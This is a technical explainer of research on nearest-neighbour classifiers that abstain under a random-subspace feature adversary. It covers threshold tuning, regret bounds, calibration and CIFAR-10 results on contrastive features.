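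This method needs no labels and no model of the adversary, but it does not account for the robust error. It gives the same τ whether the nearest dogs are 3 or 30 away from the cats, so the designer still has to measure the robust error afterwards.

### The robust Chow objective

To weigh both measures at once, Balcan and colleagues define the robust Chow objective

l(τ) = robust error at τ + c × natural abstention rate at τ,

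where c is the cost of abstaining on a natural input, relative to a cost of 1 for a robust error. In the earlier table of ten inputs, the robust error was 0.3 and the abstention rate 0.2, so with c = 0.5 the objective is 0.4. A rule that always abstains scores exactly c, so any threshold that scores more than c is worse than having no classifier.

Balcan and colleagues suggest c = 1/2 for a designer who would accept one more percentage point of abstention in return for two fewer points of robust error. If the designer is indifferent to that trade, their formula gives c = 2 instead. With c = 1/2, an extra point of abstention is worthwhile when it removes more than half a point of error.

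In the robust version, a finite threshold can be optimal even when c is 1 or higher, whereas Chow's original rule never abstains between two classes once c reaches 0.5. This is because refusing an attacked input carries no penalty, and a threshold that refuses hardly any natural inputs may still refuse most attacked ones.

For a single test set, finding the best τ is easy once the designer can compute the robust error. As τ increases between two neighbouring distances in the sorted list, the abstention rate is constant and the robust error can only rise. The best τ is therefore either 0 or just above one of the distances, so a test set of 1,000 inputs needs at most 1,000 evaluations. The designer can estimate the robust error by drawing random subspaces, simulating the attack on each test input and averaging the results.

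### Two segments in a plane

Balcan and colleagues work out the best threshold for one simple case (Theorem 5.2, or Theorem 20 in some copies). The feature space is a plane. Class A is spread evenly along one segment and class B along another on the same line, each of length D, with a gap of r between the segments. Each class has m training points, and the adversary gets one random direction.

An input of class A abstains if no training point lies within τ of it on its own segment. Averaging over the segment gives the natural abstention rate for τ up to D/2:

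(1/(m + 1)) · [2(1 − τ/D)^(m+1) + (m − 1)(1 − 2τ/D)^(m+1)].

The first term comes from inputs near the ends of a segment, which have neighbours mainly on one side, and the second comes mostly from inputs in the middle.

To get a wrong answer, the adversary has to come within τ of the closest training point of class B. If that point is at distance s, the successful directions form an angle of arcsin(τ/s) on either side of it. Balcan and colleagues put the probability at (1/π) arcsin(τ/s), which is about τ/(πr) when D and τ are small compared with r. The slope of the objective is then approximately

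1/(πr) − (2c/D) · [(1 − τ/D)^m + (m − 1)(1 − 2τ/D)^m].

With D = 1, r = 10 and c = 1, the slope is zero at τ = 0.0458 for m = 100 and at τ = 0.0056 for m = 1,000.

This calculation is missing a factor of two. The printed proof uses the probability (1/π) arcsin(τ/s), which covers only forward moves along the random direction. The adversary in the model can move both ways along the line, which doubles the probability. The theorem gives τ = 0 as the best threshold when πcr/D ≤ 1/m, but the printed slope at τ = 0, 1/(πr) − 2cm/D, is guaranteed to be nonnegative only under the stricter condition 2πcr/D ≤ 1/m. Doubling the first term to 2/(πr) gives the theorem's condition exactly, so the theorem fits the two-way adversary. The correction lowers the best threshold by about 10%.

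| Training points per class | Gap r | Cost c | Best τ, forward moves only | Best τ, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.0458 | 0.0414 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0324 | 0.0288 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.0632 | 0.0575 |

The threshold depends most on the amount of training data. With ten times as many points, neighbouring points are about ten times closer together, so a much smaller τ covers the segment. Changing the cost or the gap by a factor of ten moves the threshold by less than half. In the theorem, the best τ is of the order of D log(πcrm/D)/m. The values in the last column are roughly half of this expression, because an input in the middle of a segment can be close to a training point on either side.

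A threshold tuned for one amount of data can do badly with another. If the designer tunes τ to 0.0052 for 1,000 points per class and then uses it with 100, the rule abstains on about 35% of natural inputs. Using 0.0414, the value tuned for 100 points, with 1,000 makes the objective about seven times larger than necessary, though still only 0.26%. For m = 100 and r = 10, always abstaining is best only if c is below about 1/3,100.

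The robust error in this example grows in proportion to τ because the plane has only two dimensions. In 512 dimensions with 50,000 training points, the earlier bound for one random direction is below 0.01% for any input whose closest wrong-class training point is more than 1.04τ away. The robust error is then at most the share of inputs with a wrong-class training point within 1.04τ, plus 0.01%. So a designer facing this adversary could choose τ largely by comparing each test input's distance to the closest training point with its distance to the closest training point of another class.

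### Batches that arrive one after another

A designer may want a single threshold that works for many related tasks, such as classifying pictures from different cameras. Balcan and colleagues treat choosing this threshold as an online learning problem with T rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. The designer chooses a threshold τ_t before seeing the round's data.
2. A batch of b unattacked test inputs arrives, and the designer incurs the loss l_t(τ_t), the robust Chow objective on that batch.
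3. The designer learns the whole curve l_t(τ), and so also how every other threshold would have done.

The third step requires the true labels of the batch but no real attacks, because the designer computes the robust error from the model of the adversary.

The designer's regret is their total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold, which is known only in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the designer's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed threshold or falls below it.

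Gradient descent, the usual way to tune a continuous parameter, does not work here. The abstention rate drops by 1/b each time τ passes the distance from a test input to its closest training point, and is otherwise constant. The slope of l_t therefore reflects only the robust error, which rises with τ, so gradient descent keeps lowering the threshold until the rule abstains on everything.

Any other method can fail too if the jumps are in bad enough positions. Suppose thresholds range from 0 to 1, and in each round the loss is 0 on one side of a jump and 1 on the other. The first jump is at 0.5, and a coin toss decides which side has no loss. Each later jump is in the middle of the interval that has had no loss so far, and another coin toss decides which side is good. The expected loss is 1/2 per round whatever threshold the designer picks. Yet after 20 rounds, every threshold in an interval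 about a millionth wide would have had no loss.

### Dispersion

The coin-toss example is hard because the jumps fall in an ever smaller interval. The dispersion condition rules this out. A sequence of loss functions is (w, k)-dispersed if every interval of length w contains jumps from at most k of the functions. Each function must also be Lipschitz between its jumps.

Suppose ten functions have one jump each, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. An interval of length 0.15 can contain at most two of these jumps, so the sequence is (0.15, 2)-dispersed. If all ten jumps instead lay between 0.500 and 0.501, one interval of length 0.15 would contain all of them, and k would have to be 10. A threshold close to the best one does almost as well in nearly every round of the first sequence, but in the second, a threshold only 0.001 from the best could do much worse in all ten rounds.

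The idea comes from *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017), which studies how to choose among algorithms for a particular application. It shows that many problems in algorithm and auction design reduce to optimising dispersed functions.

### The exponential forecaster

Balcan and colleagues choose the thresholds with the exponential forecaster, a method from the same earlier work. The forecaster keeps a weight for every threshold between 0 and a maximum τmax.

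1. Give every threshold the weight 1.
2. Draw τ_t at random, with probability density proportional to the weights, and use it for the next batch.
3. When the batch has arrived, turn the loss of every threshold into a score between 0 and 1, u_t(τ) = 1 − l_t(τ)/(1 + c).
4. Multiply the weight of each threshold by e^(λu_t(τ)), where λ is a step size between 0 and 1. Return to step 2.

Suppose that τmax is 2 and c is 1, and that in every batch the loss is 1 for thresholds below 1 and 0.2 for thresholds above 1. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. With λ = 0.5, each round multiplies the upper half's weight relative to the lower half's by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The forecaster picks from the upper half with probability 50% in the first round, 55% in the second, 88% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

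The forecaster never uses a slope, so flat stretches and jumps do not mislead it. It needs a range of good thresholds wide enough to start with a reasonable share of the weight, and dispersion guarantees one. Consider an interval of length w that contains the best fixed threshold.

- At most k of the functions jump inside the interval. These rounds can make another threshold in it worse than the best one by at most k in total score.
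- In the remaining rounds, the score changes by at most Lw across the interval, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the pieces. Over T rounds this adds at most TLw.
- The interval starts with a share w/τmax of the total weight. With a suitable λ, finding a group with this share costs the forecaster a regret of the order of √(T log(τmax/w)).

The total regret is therefore O(√(T log(τmax/w)) + k + TLw). A wider interval is easier to find but contains more jumps, so the bound is smallest at a width that balances the terms.

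### The regret bound

Balcan and colleagues apply this to the thresholded rule by showing that the robust error is Lipschitz in τ and that the jumps in the abstention rate are dispersed.

Raising τ slightly helps the adversary only if the random subspace passes a wrong-class training point at a distance between the old and the new threshold. The geometry of the earlier error bound limits the probability of this, and a union bound over the training points gives a Lipschitz constant of

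L = O(m · τmax^(n2 − n3 − 1) / r^(n2 − n3)).

The abstention rate jumps between the thresholds τ and τ + w only if some training point lies between these two distances from a test input. The shell between these distances has volume at most of order wτmax^(n2 − 1). If the data's probability density is at most κ everywhere, the expected number of jumps per batch in an interval of length w is therefore at most of order κbmwτmax^(n2 − 1).

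Over T rounds, k is at most T times this number, plus a random fluctuation of the order of √(T log(b/δ)). Balcan and colleagues choose w = 1/(κbmτmax^(n2 − 1)√T), which brings the expected jumps down to √T. Their result (Theorem 17 in some copies) is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is

O(√(n2 T log(κmbτmaxT/δ))).

The average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, apart from the logarithm. The factor n2 appears because the logarithm contains τmax to the power n2.

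In practice, a designer will usually estimate the robust error from s randomly drawn subspaces. The estimated curve is also a step function, with a jump wherever the adversary first succeeds on some input in some subspace. Because the subspaces are random, these jumps are also spread out. Balcan and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound for the estimated losses (Theorem 18 in the same copies), with κmsbτmaxT/δ inside the logarithm. Sampling more subspaces therefore barely affects the bound. But this regret is measured on the estimated losses, so the designer still needs enough samples for the estimates to be close to the true losses.

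These bounds are reassuring for very large T, but a designer can learn little from them about how soon to rely on the result. Data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 512 dimensions have a density of about 10^380, because the ball's volume is tiny. With this density as κ, a hidden constant of 1, 50,000 training points and batches of 100, the bound on the average regret falls below 0.1 only after more than 40 million batches. Actual learning may be much faster. The proof treats n2 and n3 as constants, so the O-notation hides the volume of the shell, which is tiny for the same reason that κ is huge.

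### What the guarantee requires

The designer has to know the distribution of the adversary's subspaces, because every loss comes from a simulated attack. If real attackers tend to use other directions, the forecaster learns the best threshold for the simulated adversary rather than the real one.

The theorem also assumes that the data have a bounded density in the full feature space. Data on a curve or other lower-dimensional surface have no such density, so the theorem doesn't cover the example of the two segments. It doesn't cover AlexNet's feature vectors either, because many of their coordinates are exactly zero. The proof needs only that the distances to the closest training points don't concentrate around particular values, which may still hold in such cases. The lemma about the jumps also assumes that the data's support is convex. Separated classes cannot satisfy this, but the lemma's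 proof uses only the density bound.

The third requirement is that τmax be far below r, the smallest distance between points of different labels. One mislabelled image can break it. Even with clean data, the best threshold may exceed τmax, because it can be almost as large as r when the adversary moves inputs along one random direction. Balcan and colleagues suggest a τmax of the order of m^(−1/n2), the typical distance to the closest training point. With m = 50,000 training points in n2 = 512 dimensions, this is 0.98, and more data would hardly reduce it.

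Finally, the designer must see the whole loss curve after each round. Balcan and colleagues leave open the case of bandit feedback, in which the designer learns only the loss of the threshold used.

The batches can come from different distributions. An opponent may even choose the distribution for each round, as long as every distribution meets the density limit.

Balcan and colleagues write that their approach, unlike typical hyperparameter tuning, "provably converges to a global optimum". The optimum is the best fixed τ for the robust Chow objective against the random-subspace adversary. The objective can still be large at this τ if no threshold works well, and the chosen threshold may not protect against other attacks.

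### Calibrating on a held-out sample

When all the data come from one distribution, simpler methods give guarantees without any limit on the density. Conformal prediction methods, for example, set thresholds by the rank of a new example among held-out ones. For an abstention budget of 1%, they can sort the distances from 999 held-out inputs to their closest training points and set τ just above the 990th. A new natural input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it lies beyond the 990th distance with a probability of at most 1%. This bound holds on average over possible held-out samples, and it fails if the data drift.

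The designer can use the same argument to limit the robust error. For each held-out input, the designer draws one random subspace and computes the critical threshold, above which the adversary wins. Since the robust error never falls as τ rises, setting τ to the 10th smallest of 999 critical thresholds keeps the robust error at 1% or less, averaged in the same way. The designer can meet both limits if this τ is at least as large as the one from the abstention budget.

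The robust Chow objective can also be tuned this way. The natural abstention rate at τ is the probability that a distance is at least τ, and the robust error is the probability that a critical threshold is below τ. Both are functions of τ, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds how far each can differ from its estimate at any point. About 5,500 independent held-out inputs, with one random subspace each, are enough to estimate both functions to within two percentage points everywhere with 95% confidence, regardless of the dimension. The online theorem is therefore most useful when the distribution changes from batch to batch.

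Work on selective classification (classification with abstention) often controls the selective risk instead, which is the share of wrong answers among the inputs the classifier answers. If a classifier with a threshold fixed in advance answers 300 held-out inputs without a mistake, its selective risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. But this confidence applies only to natural inputs. If a network separates its classes perfectly, the plain nearest-neighbour rule has zero selective risk on natural data and never abstains. Calibration on that data would therefore choose an infinite τ, which the random-subspace adversary could exploit.

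Selective classification can have guarantees under attack if the designer knows something about the attacked inputs. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Goldwasser and others, in which the learner receives unlabelled examples from the adversarial test distribution in advance. The random-subspace model doesn't need such examples, but the designer must know how the subspaces are distributed.

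### A separate threshold for each training point

A single τ is the same for every training point, although some points lie much closer to other classes than others do. In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues give each training point its own threshold. They split the labelled data into a set A, which the rule uses for classification, and a larger set B. The threshold of a point in A is its distance to the closest point in B with a different label.

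A new dog picture is within the threshold of a training cat only if it is closer to that cat than any non-cat in B is. If the new picture and the points in B are drawn at random from the same distribution, the probability of this is at most 1/(m_B + 1), where m_B is the size of B. A union bound over the m_A points in A gives at most m_A/(m_B + 1). With 100 points in A and 10,000 in B, fewer than 1% of new inputs lie within the threshold of a wrong-class training point, on average over the draws.

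This guarantee covers only natural inputs, since an attacked feature vector is no longer a random draw from the data. A small change extends it to attacks, though Balcan and colleagues do not state this. Suppose the designer multiplies all the thresholds by 0.9. For at least 99% of natural inputs, every wrong-class training point is farther away than its original threshold. By the cone argument, the adversary with one random direction then reaches any given one of these points with probability at most 0.9^(n2 − 1). The robust error is therefore at most 1% plus 100 × 0.9^511, and the second term is negligible.

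This bound does not require the classes to be separated. Where the classes touch, the thresholds become small and the rule abstains more, so the designer still has to check the natural abstention rate.

### Related tasks and several parameters

The exponential forecaster starts with equal weights on all thresholds, so it doesn't use what the designer may have learned from earlier tasks. In *Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions*, Balcan, Khodak and colleagues (2021) show how to learn both the starting weights and the step size from a series of tasks. They prove that, asymptotically, the average regret per task depends on how much the near-optimal regions of different tasks overlap. One of their two applications is robust meta-learning.

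The starting weights enter the regret analysis through the term log(τmax/w), which is the logarithm of 1 over the good interval's share of the starting weight. With τmax = 3 and w = 0.001, it is log 3,000, or 8.0. If earlier tasks let the designer put half of the starting weight on a region of width 0.1 that contains the good interval, the share rises to 0.005 and the logarithm falls to 5.3. If the tasks have little in common, the starting weights may favour the wrong region, and the forecaster then takes longer to find the right one.

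Balcan and colleagues analyse τ with the removal distance σ fixed, although tuning both together worked better in their experiments. Theory for tuning several parameters is more recent. According to *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026), jumps in the loss are a main difficulty, and a 2025 framework for problems where each setting requires retraining the model handled only one parameter at a time. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) also studies several parameters.

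*Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) applies the approach to training. It gives polynomial bounds on how much data is needed to tune the step sizes of gradient descent, including for networks that start from pre-trained weights.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

No choice of τ improves both measures at once, and *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, under its definitions, no other way of abstaining can either. The paper studies two classes with known probability densities and a fixed decision boundary, and adds a region where the classifier abstains. The nominal error is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it answers wrongly.

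They prove that enlarging the abstention region, whatever its shape, always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. This follows directly from the definitions. The nominal error rises by the probability of the natural inputs in the added region that the classifier used to get right, and the adversarial error falls by the probability of the attacked inputs there that it used to get wrong.

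The first half of the theorem depends on counting an abstention as 1, the same as an error. Abstaining on an input that the classifier would have got wrong then leaves the nominal error unchanged. If an abstention instead counts as c < 1, as in Chow's loss, it lowers the loss on that input, so abstaining on ambiguous inputs can reduce the natural loss and the adversarial error together.

The theorem also assumes that every added region contains natural inputs. Abstaining in a region without any causes no natural refusals. When the classes are tight and far apart, lowering the nearest-neighbour rule's threshold τ from infinity to just above the largest distance between a natural input and its closest training point can therefore remove almost all robust error without refusing any natural input. The trade-off between robust error and natural refusals begins only when τ falls below that distance.

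Al Makdah and colleagues choose an abstention region by minimising the adversarial error subject to a limit on the nominal error, which is similar to the abstention budget. For a single feature with several decision boundaries, they show that the best region has a nominal error equal to the limit. They also show that extending this region slightly at any edge removes the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the designer could lower the adversarial error at the same nominal error by shrinking the region at one edge and extending it at another. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the problem can have several local solutions. A single τ cannot equalise this rate across all training points, which is another reason to consider separate thresholds.

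Their attacker is weaker than the random-subspace adversary in one respect. It does not respond when the abstention region grows, so the distribution of attacked inputs stays the same. In the model of Balcan and colleagues, the adversary knows τ and picks its best move for each value, but lowering τ never raises the robust error.

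## Measured results on contrastive features

Balcan and colleagues tested the thresholded rule on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained two networks by contrastive learning, one with labels and one without. They then tested each against an adversary that could move features along one random direction. At the best settings, the network trained with labels had a robust error of 4.8% and abstained on 3.3% of unperturbed images. The network trained without labels had a robust error of 9.4% and abstained on 12.9%.

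### Contrastive learning

Ordinary training adjusts a network until its last layer gives the right labels. Contrastive learning works on the feature vectors directly, so that pictures that belong together end up close and other pictures end up far apart. Write d_ij for the distance between the feature vectors of pictures i and j. The loss for picture i is

−log( Σ_j e^(−d_ij²/T) / Σ_k e^(−d_ik²/T) ),

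where j runs over the other pictures of the same class, k runs over all other pictures, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pictures.

Suppose T is 0.5 and a cat picture has another cat at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The other cat contributes e^−2, or 0.135, and the dog e^−8, or 0.0003. The fraction is 0.998 and the loss is close to zero. If the other cat and the dog swap places, the fraction falls to 0.0025 and the loss rises to 6. The network can reduce the loss by pulling the cats together, which raises the top of the fraction, or by pushing the dog away, which lowers the bottom.

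A lower temperature gives more weight to the closest picture. With the cat at distance 1 and the dog at 1.1, the fraction is 0.60 at T = 0.5 and 0.89 at T = 0.1. Balcan and colleagues describe the loss as a smooth version of a nearest-neighbour loss. The loss also fits their error bound, which improves when other classes are far away and when training points of the same class are close enough for the designer to use a small τ.

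Self-supervised contrastive learning uses no class labels. It makes altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and treats only copies of the same picture as a matching pair. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, training therefore pushes the features of each cat picture away from those of about 51 other cat pictures. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* calls such pairs of same-class pictures false negative pairs. It finds that they spread the features evenly over a sphere, which makes the networks more sensitive to perturbations than supervised ones.

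### The two networks

Both networks are ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer design, and produce 512 features. The self-supervised one follows SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, with T = 0.5. The supervised one follows a 2020 method by Khosla and others, with T = 0.1. Both use batches of 512 pictures and alter them in the same four ways: cropping and resizing, flipping, distorting colours, and sometimes converting to grey.

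Each network has a small extra part, called a projection head, on top of its 512 features. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of this head and discards the head after training, so the loss shapes distances between the 512-dimensional vectors only indirectly.

For comparison, Balcan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each network's features. These classifiers mislabeled 8.9% of unattacked test pictures with the self-supervised features and 5.6% with the supervised ones. Robust error was 100% for both, because a linear classifier gives different labels to the two ends of almost every line.

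### Computing the attack exactly

Researchers usually test a defence by searching for successful attacks, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. In this model, an algorithm can determine whether an attack exists. It works as follows for a test picture of a cat and one random draw of the subspace S.

1. Take a training point P that isn't a cat, and find the point of F(x) + S closest to P.
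2. If no training cat is closer to that point than P is, the point is the candidate.
3. Otherwise, keep only the part of F(x) + S where P is at least as close as every training cat. If nothing is left, go on to the next P. If something is left, the candidate is the point in it closest to P.
4. If the candidate is less than τ from P, the attack succeeds. If not, go on to the next P.

If the algorithm runs out of points P, the adversary cannot win in this subspace. Any winning point must lie within τ of some wrong-class P and be closer to P than to all the cats. The candidate for that P satisfies the same conditions and is at least as close to P, so the algorithm would have found it. Conversely, the closest training point to any candidate that passes step 4 has a wrong label (ignoring ties), so the rule answers wrongly there.

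Step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. Each training cat rules out the points on its own side of a flat boundary. With one random direction, the remaining points form a stretch of the line.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows both branches. The training cats are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the training dog is at (10, 0), and the new cat is at (3, 0). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the point closest to the dog is (5.52, 3.36). It is 5.60 from the dog and 5.63 from the closest cat, so the attack succeeds if τ is above 5.60. Along (0.28, 0.96), the point closest to the dog is still much closer to a cat than to the dog. The adversary has to continue to (5.5, 8.57), which is 9.68 from both the dog and the cat at (1, 0), so the attack works only if τ is above 9.68.

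Balcan and colleagues call the resulting robustness "certified" because the calculation is exact for each subspace drawn, so the reported robust error doesn't depend on the skill of an attacker. The average over random draws is still an estimate. This use of "certified" differs from the usual one, which refers to a proof that no change to an image up to a given size can alter the label.

The attack moves feature vectors directly, without changing any image, so these results don't measure how attacks on images move features. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found marked differences between the representations of attacked and clean images in networks with standard training, including contrastive ones.

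### Errors and refusals

The table gives the results for one random direction. Natural error is the share of unattacked test pictures that the rule answers wrongly. It doesn't include refusals, although Laidlaw and Feizi's definition does.

| Training | τ | σ | Natural error | Robust error | Natural abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 2.7 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
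| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 0 | 14.3% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10.0% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 2.7 | 6.2% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 0 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
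| Supervised | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.6% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The sum of robust error and abstention, which is the robust Chow objective with c = 1, is lowest at τ = 3.0 and σ = 2.7 for the self-supervised network (22.3%) and at τ = σ = 2.0 for the supervised one (8.1%). The setting τ = σ = 3.0 is better when c, the weight on abstention, is below 0.40 for the self-supervised network or below about 0.27 for the supervised one.

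Comparing these errors with the linear classifier's 100% slightly overstates the rule's advantage, since a linear classifier does as badly as possible against this adversary. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so by the earlier bound no classifier that must answer can have a robust error below 90%. Balcan and colleagues report a robust accuracy of roughly 0% for the plain nearest-neighbour rule, which is no better than the linear classifier's.

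The abstaining classifier labels fewer unattacked images correctly than the linear classifier does. The share falls from 94.4% to 92.6% for the supervised network at its best setting, and from 91.1% to 79.9% for the self-supervised network.

Most of the remaining robust error at these settings comes from pictures that the rule gets wrong without any attack. These account for 7.2 points of the self-supervised network's 9.4% error and 4.1 points of the supervised network's 4.8%. The adversary adds the other 2.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

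The table shows that for a fixed τ the supervised network abstains less, but its robust error is higher in all six pairs of settings. Balcan and colleagues write that its robust accuracy is also higher, which the table contradicts. The likely reason is that the two networks place their features at different scales, so τ = 3.0 is a looser threshold for one than for the other. The supervised network does offer a better trade-off once the designer has tuned τ and σ for it.

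### Deletion does more than the threshold

Lowering the threshold alone works badly on the self-supervised features. Without deletion, lowering τ from 3.0 to 2.0 reduces robust error by 14.5 points but raises abstention by 26.5 points. Keeping τ at 3.0 and deleting training points with σ = 2.7 reduces robust error by 31.3 points and raises abstention by only 10.7 points.

Most of the pictures the rule refuses would also have been labelled correctly. The plain nearest-neighbour rule gets 15.5% of the unattacked test pictures wrong. With τ = 2.0 and no deletion, the rule refuses 28.7% of the pictures, but its natural error only falls to 14.3%. So only about 4% of the refused pictures would have received a wrong label, while 20% of the remaining answers are wrong. On these features, distance from the training data is a poor sign that an ordinary picture is hard to classify, so a designer can't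 rely on τ to reduce everyday mistakes as well as protect against attacks.

Deletion reduces both kinds of mistake. The classifier then either labels test images near the deleted training points using a more typical neighbour or abstains. For the supervised network with τ = 2.0, deletion with σ = 2.0 lowers the robust error from 33.4% to 4.8% and raises abstention only from 0.0% to 3.3%. This suggests that a fairly small part of the training set caused most of the errors.

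The results are sensitive to the choice of σ. When σ is 1.8 instead of 2.0, the supervised network's robust error jumps to 22.0%, and a similar jump occurs at τ = 3.0. The theorem on deletion doesn't cover these settings, so it can't be used to predict where the jump occurs. Balcan and colleagues also find that too large a σ can make the trade-off worse.

Lowering τ and σ together can increase both robust error and abstention. For the self-supervised network, going from τ = 3.0 and σ = 2.7 to τ = 2.0 and σ = 1.8 keeps their ratio the same but raises the robust error from 9.4% to 17.7% and abstention from 12.9% to 29.9%. For a fixed σ, a lower τ can never raise the robust error, so the smaller σ must have caused that increase.

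### Why the errors are not close to zero

For well-separated inputs, the error bound for one random direction is almost zero, but the measured robust errors range from 1.2% to 60.5%. These errors are consistent with the bound if, for many test images, the distance r to the closest training point from a different class is not well above τ.

Balcan and colleagues report a ratio rather than r itself. The ratio is the distance from a test picture to the closest training picture of its own class, divided by the distance to the closest one of another class. It is below 1 for 84.5% of the test pictures with the self-supervised network and for 94.3% with the supervised one.

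These figures are the accuracy of the plain nearest-neighbour rule, which is right exactly when the ratio is below 1. The paper's appendix reports the same two percentages for that rule. The percentages don't show that the classes are far apart. For example, a cat whose closest training cat is at distance 2.9 and whose closest training dog is at distance 3.0 counts towards the 84.5%, although the bound gives it no protection at τ = 3.0 or even at 2.95. Balcan and colleagues also show a two-dimensional plot with well-separated clusters, but they made it with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together and can badly distort larger distances.

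The robust errors are better evidence about r. By the earlier bound, almost all of the robust error must come from inputs with a wrong-class training point within 1.04τ. The share of such inputs is therefore at least the robust error without deletion, apart from sampling error.

| Network | Wrong-class training point within 2.08 | Within 3.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | at least 26% of test pictures | at least 41% |
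| Supervised | at least 33% | at least 60% |

If the theorem and the calculation are both right, the large errors must come from inputs whose r is not well above τ, and there must be many such inputs. Checking this independently would require the value of r for each test picture and a record of whether the attack on it succeeded.

An input with a wrong-class training point inside the threshold may still be safe, because the points the adversary can reach within the threshold of that training point may all be closer to a training point of the input's own class. Suppose a test cat has the same features as a training cat, and the only training dog is at a distance r of at most τ. The adversary has to reach a point that is within τ of the dog and closer to the dog than to the cat. On a line from the cat at an angle φ to the dog's direction, the first point as close to the dog as to the cat is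 r/(2 cos φ) from both, so the attack works only if cos φ is greater than r/(2τ).

At r = τ, the line would have to point within 60° of the direction of the dog, which happens about once in 10³³ draws in 512 dimensions. The chance is about 2.4% at r = 0.2τ and reaches one half only at about r = 0.06τ. Thousands of dogs in different directions give the adversary more chances, but the same condition applies to each dog. The error bound ignores this protection because it counts any point within τ of a dog as a success for the adversary.

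The inputs most at risk are therefore those with wrong-class points far inside the threshold, or those with no training point of their own class much closer than the wrong-class points. The ratio measured by Balcan and colleagues would be informative about the second group if they reported its full distribution in numbers. For example, the share of pictures with a ratio below 0.5 would be a much better indicator of safety than the share below 1.

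### More than one random direction

The exact calculation becomes slow when the number of adversary directions, n3, is large, so Balcan and colleagues use a simpler attack for larger n3 in the appendix. For each training point, the attack moves the test features to the point in the adversary's subspace closest to that training point, and it checks for wrong answers only at these points.

When τ is large, this attack can miss almost all the errors that an exact attack would find. On a random line in 512 dimensions, the point closest to a training picture at distance D is typically only about D/23 from the starting point, so the attack never explores the far ends of the line. Against the plain nearest-neighbour rule, robust accuracy under this attack is 81.5% for the self-supervised network and 93.5% for the supervised one, while the exact attack reduces both to roughly zero. Balcan and colleagues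 consider the attack a good approximation for small τ. Its results are best read as lower bounds on the robust error.

| n3 | Self-supervised, τ = 1.0 | Self-supervised, τ = 0.8 | Supervised, τ = 1.0 | Supervised, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| 200 | 8.9% | 1.4% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

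The errors rise slowly at first and then faster, as the theory predicts. With 200 of the 512 directions, an adversary can typically bring an input within τ of a given training point that starts 1.28τ away. By the exact formula, inputs with r above 1.5τ have a risk below 1%, even with 50,000 training points. The 25.3% error at τ = 1.0 therefore implies that about a quarter of the test pictures have a wrong-class training point within a distance of 1.5 on the supervised features.

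The self-supervised network's low errors look better than they are because the appendix omits the natural abstention rate. Its "abstain" figure is the share of refusals among inputs that the plain nearest-neighbour rule would get wrong. At τ = 0.8 this is 100% for the self-supervised network on unattacked pictures, but a rule that refused every picture would also score 100%. The natural abstention rate was already 28.7% at τ = 2.0 without deletion, and it can only be the same or higher at τ = 0.8.

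## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversary's directions were random. The measured errors show how the rule performs if real attacks resemble this model of the adversary, but not whether they do. That depends on how trained networks respond to small changes in an image.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| The adversary cannot aim | The error bound for the thresholded rule |
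| The adversary controls far fewer directions than there are features | The same error bound, even if the directions are random |
| The adversary can move features any distance | The proof that every classifier that must answer loses |
| Natural inputs lie far from training points of other classes | The error bound, and the rule may be wrong without any attack |

### Directions the adversary cannot aim

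The error bound holds only if the adversary's directions do not depend on where the other classes lie. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tested whether a small change to a picture can steer its features towards a chosen target. They paired a source picture with an unrelated guide picture, then searched for a version of the source with features as close as possible to the guide's. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see. Most of their tests used the 4,096 features of the seventh layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet.

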